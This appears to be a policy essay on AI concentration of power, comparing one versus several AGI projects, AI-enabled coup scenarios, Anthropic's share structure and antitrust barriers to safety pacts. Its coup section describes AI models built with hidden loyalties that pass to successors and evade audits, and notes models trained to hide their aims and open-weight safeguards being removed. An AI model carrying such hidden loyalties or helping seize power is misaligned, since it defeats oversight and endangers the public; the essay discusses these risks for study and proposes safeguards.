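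This works only if one defender's success protects everybody. If each of the 100 defenders can protect only one building, about 95 buildings remain open to attack. Software is closer to the first case, because a programmer can write a fix once and copy it at almost no cost. Disease is closer to the second, as Covid-19 showed: companies took most of a year to develop and test the first vaccines, and health services then had to inject people one at a time. More defenders are therefore less reassuring in biology than in computing.

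Secrecy can also hide mistakes from people who might catch them. The hydrogen bomb that the US Atomic Energy Commission tested in 1954 was much stronger than predicted because its designers wrongly left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Few physicists outside the programme could have checked the calculation, though nobody knows whether outside review would have found the error. Publication might also slow a race, as it does in Gan's model, but it gives attackers the same information.

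In *Written comments for Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology*, a 2024 response to proposals to limit access to DNA synthesis (the manufacture of DNA to order), the biologist Rob Carlson argues that restrictions can make people less safe. He estimates that biotechnology contributed at least $550 billion to the American economy in 2021. He argues that when many people want a product and many can make it, restrictions encourage piracy, and the authorities then know less about who is doing what. He sees no data showing that regulating such technologies improves security, and he wants regulators to explain why their plans would not make things worse.

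Illegal drugs are a partial test of Carlson's argument. After the United States restricted sales of cold medicines used to make methamphetamine in the mid-2000s, the number of small American laboratories fell, but large producers in Mexico supplied the market instead. Farmers in Gujarat likewise planted unlicensed engineered cotton. Far fewer people want a deadly virus than want drugs or cheap seed, so there would be no comparable market for one. But Carlson's argument depends on ordinary biologists wanting cheap DNA, because an illegal supplier that served them could also serve an attacker.

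Bostrom would prefer to have a few closely monitored companies supply DNA than to let anyone buy a synthesis machine. This would make screening easier but also create the market power that opponents of monopoly fear. Brookings' *Do-it-yourself biology shows safety risks of an open innovation movement*, however, warns that amateur groups are unregulated and lack training in safety and ethics. It cites Carlson's own 2005 report that someone could equip a genetic engineering laboratory at home for as little as $1,000.

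### The danger of watching everyone

If a single person could destroy a city with common materials, licensing suppliers would not be enough. Bostrom describes a surveillance system that might be enough, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings, and officials send police or a drone if someone seems to be preparing an attack. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Effective world government might also be necessary, because one country that refused to watch its citizens could endanger all the others.

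Bostrom does not recommend building this system now. He acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never lose power. But he warns that a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, while the system would take years to build. A government might therefore have to build it before anyone knew whether it was needed.

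False alarms would be a serious problem even with honest officials. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities were destroyed, the public might accept jailing 100 innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters worldwide, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that expanded surveillance could itself radicalise people. He suggests mapping in advance which lines of research lead to dangerous technologies. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* rejects worldwide surveillance because it could make totalitarian rule more likely, perhaps permanently.

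Rummel estimated that totalitarian governments caused 138 million deaths between 1900 and 1987, whereas Bostrom's threshold for devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths at today's population. Judged by deaths alone, surveillance might be worth the risk if it reliably prevented a likely catastrophe. But the governments Rummel counted had foreign rivals, and most eventually fell or became less brutal. A world government that could detect every conspiracy might not fall or become less brutal.

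### Do more nuclear states make war less likely?

Nuclear weapons have spread slowly enough for scholars to observe the effects. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) argued that more nuclear states might be better. In his view, governments go to war carelessly when they expect an easy victory, as Britain and France did against Russia in the 1850s. Nuclear weapons make them cautious, because even the winner could lose its cities. A state that can retaliate after an attack also has less need to conquer territory to protect itself.

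Waltz thought it fortunate that nuclear weapons spread slowly, since sudden changes can unsettle relations between states. His argument relies on deterrence, which requires that the victim can identify and punish the attacker. It therefore has little bearing on terrorists, who may have no territory to lose.

Scott Sagan of Stanford University disagreed, and he and Waltz published their debate as a book in 1995. According to Stanford FSI's *Arms Control*, Sagan starts from the fact that military organisations and civilian bureaucracies control the weapons, not "states" or "statesmen". Officers follow routines, protect their own services and hide mistakes. Deterrence can fail even under rational leaders if officers attack a rival before its weapons are ready, leave their own weapons vulnerable to a first strike, or let one go off by accident. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later edition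 of the debate, summarises Sagan's argument that new nuclear states lack adequate controls over their weapons.

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because a single disaster would prove Sagan right, whereas Waltz's prediction must hold in every case. This is the argument from numbers again, and Waltz answers that *p* is not fixed. If each new nuclear state makes the others more careful, the total risk could fall as *n* rises.

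Waltz counted seven nuclear states in 1981, including India and Israel. Pakistan and North Korea have since joined them, and South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Waltz expected this, but it is weaker evidence for his view than it sounds. There have been two or more nuclear states for 77 years. If the risk of nuclear war had been nearly 4 per cent in each of those years, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance of avoiding one throughout. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear war within the next fifty years would be 86 per cent.

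India and Pakistan, which both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, provide the closest test of the two theories. They had already fought three wars since 1947, and in 1999 they fought again in the Kargil district of Kashmir. Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026) lists further military crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. The 2025 crisis involved air strikes, drones, cyber attacks and naval manoeuvres, according to the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta*. None of these crises became a full-scale war. Nautilus Institute's *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* finds that no nuclear signal in any of them was meant to prepare for using the weapons.

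Sagan can point to other events. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed missile into Pakistan. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Waltz recognised that a nuclear state might be tempted to destroy a rival's weapons programme early. The period when a rival is still developing nuclear weapons may therefore be dangerous, even if two established nuclear states deter each other.

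Statistical studies have not settled whether nuclear weapons make war less likely. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that the odds of war fell steeply when both states in a pair had nuclear weapons and rose when only one did. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2013) noted that earlier work implied that nuclear pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars, and traced that figure to a computational error. With better methods, it found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight. These pairs may also have other reasons to avoid war, since many are far apart and wars between great powers are costly even without nuclear weapons.

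That does not show that deterrence fails. Nine states form only 36 pairs, and wars are rare, so the data could easily miss a real effect. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (Suh, 2023) reanalysed Bell and Miller's study and found that other states were less likely to target nuclear-armed ones in military disputes. This suggests that nuclear weapons benefit the states that have them, but it doesn't show that they make the world as a whole safer.

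Scholars also disagree about smaller conflicts. If both sides know that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel safer starting a limited war, an idea known as the stability-instability paradox. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) found more conventional conflict where the nuclear balance was more stable. Bell and Miller found little sign of the paradox once they accounted for how often each pair of states had fought before acquiring the weapons. The two studies address different questions, since Kroenig and Trager compare nuclear states with one another, while Bell and Miller also compare them with states that have no nuclear weapons.

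### How quickly AI capabilities spread

Nuclear weapons spread slowly because their materials are hard to make. AI models are expensive to train but cheap to copy, so they can spread much faster. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

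The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Both figures leave out unreleased models, so the most advanced developers may be further ahead of the public.

A company that keeps a model closed can watch for misuse, refuse dangerous requests and ban customers. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer can do none of these things, and a skilled user can often remove the safeguards. Keeping models closed therefore delays uncontrolled access, but only by months if other developers keep releasing open-weight models at the present rate. The value of that delay depends a good deal on how defenders use it.

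Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start in April 2026. It judged that Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models and gave access only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could find and fix faults in their own software. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

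Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Mythos was a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell whether the model was much better in practice at finding them. If AI has made flaws easier to exploit but not much easier to find, known flaws have become more dangerous, most of all for organisations that are slow to install fixes.

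If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, one as capable as Mythos Preview would appear around October or November. Project Glasswing therefore gave its members perhaps half a year before attackers could run something similar without supervision. The project helped everyone who used software its members repaired, but other organisations could not use the model to check their own systems. Anthropic also decided who got access, and such control can become a source of power.

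The restricted release shows that developers can give defenders access to a model without giving it to the public, at least for a few months. That option disappears if the first company to develop a capability releases the weights. The number of attacks the restriction prevented is unknown, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone in April.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

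On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws during audits with OpenAI and Google models and reported them to the developers, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Wide access to AI helped the defenders, since the researchers did not work for PHP.

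But news of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

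The websites' risks were closely linked because so many of them ran the same software. They were all exposed to the same flaw, but a single fix could protect them, which is when extra defenders help most. The developers still had to rely on a very large number of website owners to install the fix. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

Defenders came through the first five days better than many had feared. That does not prove that they have the advantage in general, because the people who found these flaws chose to report them. An attacker who found a similar flaw would have kept quiet, and website owners would have had no fix to install.

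## Scenario analysis: one AI project or several

Keeping a dangerous capability from the public leaves it with a few developers, perhaps only one. Nobody has yet had a monopoly on highly capable AI, so researchers can't measure how a monopolist would behave. Instead they use scenario analysis, in which they describe a possible future step by step, ask what would have to be true for each step to happen, and look for places where someone could change the outcome. Such an analysis can show that a danger is possible and what it depends on, but without past cases it can't show how likely the danger is.

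Some politicians and executives have considered creating such a monopoly. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a government programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Altman said in March 2026 that it might be better if AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) expects most democracies to gain influence through shareholdings, subsidies and contracts instead of seizing companies.

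### Merging the Western developers

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if the United States merged its leading AI developers or closed all but one. They consider the effects on racing, theft and the concentration of power.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. It would also end useful rivalry, in which companies test one another's models and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the computing power might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own developers in response, and bureaucracy might slow the American project. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to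 beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

The effect on power is clearer. A single project would have more resources than any company has now, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would probably also work more closely with the president. Congress could order the project to share its models and later repeal the order, whereas a company with rivals shares its models because it would otherwise lose customers.

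A single project would have fewer systems to protect from thieves and could use the government's best security. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might try harder and start sooner. Hadshar and Davidson don't know which effect would be larger.

They conclude, very tentatively, that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. This conclusion depends on their view that the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10 per cent. Someone who put it at 50 per cent could agree with them about every individual effect and still favour a merger. They also think that how well the projects are designed and regulated matters more than how many there are.

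Hadshar and Davidson disagree with people who think rising costs will leave only one developer anyway. They argue that high costs lead to fewer developers, but not necessarily to one. If training a model costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two developers could split the sales and each make $25 billion in profit, as long as competition between them didn't push prices down too far.

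### Objections to keeping several projects

If several developers have equally capable models, a thief needs to steal from only one of them. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 50 per cent chance of stealing from a merged project. Three separate companies would be as safe overall only if the chance of theft from each were about 21 per cent. If the spies had to divide their effort and had a 33 per cent chance against each company, the chance of at least one theft would still be 70 per cent.

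The government could perhaps protect a handful of companies as well as it could protect one, but security would have to improve a lot in either case. The research institute RAND ranks AI security on five levels. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no company had reached the third level, at which a developer can probably stop criminal gangs.

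The claim that a merged project would attract more attacks also confuses the effect of merging with the effect of faster development. If a merger speeds up development, the merged project will have a more valuable model on any given date than separate companies would have had. But equally capable models are equally worth stealing, and the merged project would probably protect its model better. Its disadvantage is that it reaches each level of capability sooner and has less time to prepare.

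More projects also mean more chances that one of them builds an AI that escapes control, just as more users mean more chances of misuse. But one careful developer might help all the others by finding a reliable way to control AI and publishing it.

Suppose that two of five developers would find a method for controlling their AI systems. If the government closed four developers at random, the remaining one would have a 40 per cent chance of being one of the two. If all five continued, two would find the method, but the other three would have uncontrolled systems until they adopted it. Five projects would be better than one only if the two successful developers shared their method quickly or could defend everyone against the other three systems. Sharing the method might mean giving competitors a valuable commercial secret.

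A merged project might also be slower. Governments concentrated nuclear fusion funding on one main type of reactor, and progress was slow for decades, although inadequate materials may have been the real obstacle. The Manhattan Project was fast, but it wasn't a merger, since no American companies were already building bombs. Hadshar and Davidson treat slowness as a disadvantage because it would shorten the US lead over China. It would be an advantage for someone who mainly fears losing control of AI, provided that China didn't overtake the US.

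### The case for a joint project

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies. Competition, shareholders and limited cash all push private developers to hurry, and they wouldn't pay for most of the harm an accident would do to others. A joint project could share the enormous cost and wait until a model had passed its tests. Elected governments would also have a better claim than a company to make decisions that affect everyone.

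The partners could also restrain one another. The United States needs Dutch and Taiwanese companies for advanced chips, so the Netherlands and Taiwan could threaten to withhold supplies. Belfield also describes chips that would begin a large training run only after every partner had approved it with a cryptographic key. Each government could then veto a large run, which would restrain a monopolist even if it had no rival developer.

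Belfield ranks three kinds of project on seven properties, with 1 as the best.

| Property | Private companies | One national project | Joint allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Security against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safety from accidents | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoiding harmful races | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Avoiding war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Resistance to misuse by whoever runs it | 2 | 3 | 1 |
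| Feasibility | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are one researcher's judgement and don't show how large the differences are. But a national project ranks last on races, war and misuse, so an argument for a joint project is not necessarily an argument for a national one.

The precedents for a joint project are imperfect. CERN, the European physics laboratory, shares expensive machines among many countries, but its research has little military value. The F-35 fighter is a closer match, because the United States led the programme and allies contributed money in return for work and aircraft, but it is known for delays and overspending. Private companies can pay more than Belfield assumed in expecting costs to drive out all but the richest. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic, a start-up in 2021, has since committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power.

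*ai centralization and the one ring* deliberately presents only the worries about a single project, but it acknowledges that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a compromise in which one body trains and tests the most advanced models while many companies adapt and sell them. This would end the race at the most dangerous stage and keep competition for customers. But they ask what would stop the central body from ignoring its limits once it became very powerful.

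### Superintelligence and democracy at home

Many Americans who want to race China to develop AI argue that China will otherwise use it to spread dictatorship. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that winning could also end American democracy. People who want to race assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, would let one state overpower every other country's army. If so, the few people who controlled it could also overpower Congress, the courts and the rest of the American armed forces. A race would increase this danger because the government would have to work quickly and secretly, with little public debate.

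This reply works only against people who accept that assumption. If AI improves gradually and other countries keep up, the winner gains less power both abroad and at home. Katzke and Futerman also move quickly from the state gaining power to its leaders gaining power. Only the United States had atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949, and no president used them to take control at home. But an atomic bomb is little use for arresting judges or policing a capital, and thousands of people had to cooperate to build and deliver one, while superintelligence might need far less human cooperation.

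They also find that the strong security a single project could offer might prevent theft but make war more likely. China could end the United States' lead by stealing an American superintelligence. If it couldn't steal it, it might attack the data centres before the project was finished.

### Three routes to a coup

Anyone planning a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how AI that outperforms top human experts could remove this obstacle.

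A leader could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only him. During a crisis, for example, an army might buy robots that follow both the law and the president, without settling what they should do when the two conflict. A second developer of equal strength would not prevent this. If both companies sold robots that obeyed the president, he would control all of them. If one company refused, the other could take the whole contract.

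The head of an AI company could instead order AI researchers to build a model that is secretly loyal to him, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including those that the army eventually buys. An equal rival would help most here. It would have the expertise to look for hidden loyalties, and an army that bought from both companies could use each one's systems to monitor the other's. But to inspect the model properly, the rival would need access to its training data and code, which companies guard closely. Splitting the army's orders between two suppliers would not be enough either, because plotters have taken power with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

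A few executives or officials could also keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design and political strategy to themselves. A second company with equally capable AI would break the first one's monopoly and could help others defend themselves. But a second company would not help if the president had exclusive access to both companies' models, or if the two companies' leaders worked together. The companies also might not stay equal. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

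Davidson and his co-authors list many remedies that don't depend on competition:

- Developers can train models to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup.
- Independent auditors can examine models, training data and code for hidden loyalties.
- Several people can have to approve any use of a model without safeguards, even by the chief executive.
- Governments can divide command of military AI among many officers and install off-switches that work independently of the AI.
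- Legislators from every major party can have the same AI advice as the president.
- Whistleblower laws can protect employees who report a plot.

A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards, but Davidson and his co-authors think the safeguards would still prevent many coups, because some people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. Audits would also be less reliable with a single project, since nobody outside it would have equal expertise and the AI it used to audit itself might share the hidden loyalty. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend against a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

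### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's 2026 prospectus is a concrete example of how a leading developer divides control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains the main classes of shares.

| Holder | Shares | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shareholders | Class A | 49.9 per cent on general matters |
| The seven founders, through a joint company | One Class F share | 50.1 per cent on general matters |
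| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | One Class T share | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven can decide. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, where control is concentrated in Musk. The founders' voting power does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

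The trust is supposed to have five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once most founders have left and their special share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Staggering the elections in this way makes a hostile takeover harder.

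This structure makes it easier for Anthropic to slow down, because investors who dislike a delay can't vote to take control away from the founders. For the same reason, shareholders could do little if the founders behaved badly. The trust could replace most of the board, but it would first have to find out that something was wrong. The risks of hidden loyalties and exclusive access depend on who can give orders to Anthropic's most capable models, which the share classes don't determine.

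Formal voting power can also matter less than it appears. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after nearly all the employees threatened to leave and the company could not work without them. If AI did most of their work, a similar threat would have much less force, whether employees used it to defend a chief executive or to oppose one.

### What 272 experts expected

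For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous answers, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that nobody would add new safeguards, then assuming that governments and organisations would take practical, cost-effective measures.

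| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts rated competition and centralisation as about equally dangerous without new safeguards, since the difference between the two ratings is much smaller than the statistical uncertainty. They expected practical measures to reduce the danger from competition by more than half, but the danger from centralisation by only about two-fifths. When Saeri and colleagues asked each expert for their three greatest concerns, 23.5 per cent included centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

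These figures do not give the probability of a coup, because Saeri and colleagues' category of centralisation also includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss alone could count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask whether one project would be safer than several. Some of the experts volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried. Earlier research found that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do.

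### Precedent and conjecture

Some steps in these scenarios have happened before in other settings, but each also requires something new.

| Step | Precedent | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Spies steal a secret project's work | Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project | The government could protect one AI developer but not several |
| A rival state speeds up in response | Cold War arms races | China has enough chips to keep up |
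| A small force takes over a country | More than 200 successful coups from 1950 to 2010 | Robots could replace the soldiers |
| An AI system hides its aims | Researchers have trained models to do this in experiments | A hidden loyalty could survive audits and pass to later models |
| Unchecked leaders do great harm | Governments without rivals | The head of an AI project would act like a dictator |

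Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The Manhattan Project is certainly a poor guide to the effects of merging existing AI companies, because it built a weapon for one government, whereas AI developers already sell to the public and compete with one another.

A detailed scenario can also seem more likely than it is. If a coup requires five steps, and each has a 50 per cent chance of happening once the previous ones have, the whole sequence has only about a 3 per cent chance. Three such routes, if independent, would raise the total to about 9 per cent. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the scenarios are more useful for choosing precautions than for predicting coups.

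The largest conjecture is that leaders will no longer need many people to cooperate. In every past coup, somebody had to persuade soldiers to obey or at least to stay in their barracks. If AI systems still depend on human technicians, officers and suppliers who can refuse to work, most routes to a coup become much harder, even if there is only one developer. If they don't, a president could still buy obedient robots from both developers when there are two of equal strength.

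## The legal record: agreements between rivals on safety

Rival AI developers could ease a race without merging if they all agreed to slow down. In the race models, a limit that binds everyone lowers the risk much more than one company's restraint does. But competitors who agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain trade.

If three AI companies agree to hold back their next models for six months while they test them, people who don't use the models face less danger from an accident. But subscribers keep paying the same monthly fee for older models, and none of the three companies has to fear losing customers to a better product. Both effects come from the same agreement, so a court can't remove the harm to customers and keep the safety benefit.

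*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argued that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust one another and have little to gain by cheating. Written commitments, inspections and penalties can help create those conditions, but they also give a court clear proof that the companies made an agreement.

### How American courts judge such agreements

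Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal *per se*, which means that once a plaintiff has proved the agreement exists, the court will not consider the reasons for it. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. People who lose money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

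In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a formal pact to pause AI development could be illegal per se because it limits output. He considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a company stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other companies then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A contract between the companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt its competitors' work.

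Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees with clients who had not yet chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had chosen competition, and the justices would not reconsider that choice for one industry. They added that countless products can cause serious harm if badly made, so exempting dangerous ones would amount to repealing the Act.

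The ruling still allows some safety agreements. Companies can argue that an agreement makes competition work better, for example by giving buyers test results they can compare, but they can't argue that competition itself is too dangerous. The argument for a pause is very close to the one they can't make. James Buchanan's polluting monopolist benefited outsiders by producing less, but competitors who agree to produce less can't use that benefit as a defence. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders, but companies couldn't count on that.

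Companies take much less legal risk if they act alone or if they jointly ask the government for a law. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying by competitors since 1961, even when the law they want would hurt their rivals.

### The carmakers' pollution agreement

In the early 1950s scientists traced much of Los Angeles's smog to car exhaust. The American carmakers began joint research on pollution controls in 1953, and in 1955 they agreed to share their patents on these controls without charge. The arrangement looked public-spirited because each company could use the others' inventions.

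In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The department alleged that the companies had agreed not to compete on pollution controls, so that none would install a device before the others. According to the complaint, they could have fitted all their 1962 models with a device that burned fumes leaking from the engine, but agreed to wait a year.

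The companies had also told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices from outside suppliers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then found they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment.

They settled the case later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the evidence. The settlement barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and required them to license their patents on the controls free of charge.

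The case shows how hard it is to tell joint safety work from joint delay, although the carmakers allegedly held back a technology that protected the public, while AI developers would be holding back one that might endanger it. The government took more than a decade to sue, and outside suppliers did more than any regulator to show what was possible. AI companies that agreed on a common testing standard could similarly be agreeing not to exceed it. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a similar pact with Daimler to avoid competing to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

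Companies can also face antitrust investigations for promising more than the law requires. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the federal government wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation and closed it the next year without taking action.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

AI companies entered 2026 with little official guidance on collaborating with competitors, because the federal antitrust agencies had withdrawn their guidelines in December 2024. The agencies asked for views on new guidelines in February 2026 but had issued none after comments closed in May, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Senators meanwhile sought a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).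 The effort, associated with the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff, had not produced a law by September.

On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter asking the US government to help build the tools for a verifiable slowdown, in case one became necessary. According to Notebookcheck, more than 1,290 people signed it, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

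Amodei went further on 12 September, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Each company would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He warned that some of the coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) that this support might include antitrust waivers.

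Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). President Trump dismissed it two days later and called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the subscribers based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

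The subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that their leaders shared an opinion. The farmers who accused the big pesticide companies of collusion lost on this point. The AI executives can also argue that they were asking for government action, which the law protects. But competitors can make an agreement without meeting in secret. If one company publicly offers to slow down when its rivals do, and they publicly accept, a court could treat the exchange as evidence of an agreement.

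### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company committed itself to four layers of control:

1. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensure that they don't break into other systems.
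2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board will oversee the work and receive the reports.

The accord is voluntary and has no common auditor or single testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). Gan points out that it also has no penalties and no limit on speed, which is why it doesn't slow the race in his model. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

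The four layers raise few antitrust problems because each company promised to control only its own models. But the signatories also agreed to meet and set common safety standards, and antitrust law applies to those meetings. The president's signature does not exempt them. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to raise prices by showing that federal officials had known about it and approved.

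### The November proposals

The accord's signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn its terms into law. On 30 November Amodei outlined legislation that would go beyond those terms. Besides risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, he wanted the government to limit the speed of AI development, partly to prevent AI systems from designing their successors without human involvement.

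Altman and Greg Brockman published a different plan the same day. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

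Pachocki suggested measuring capability by perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. Lower scores mean better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum score.

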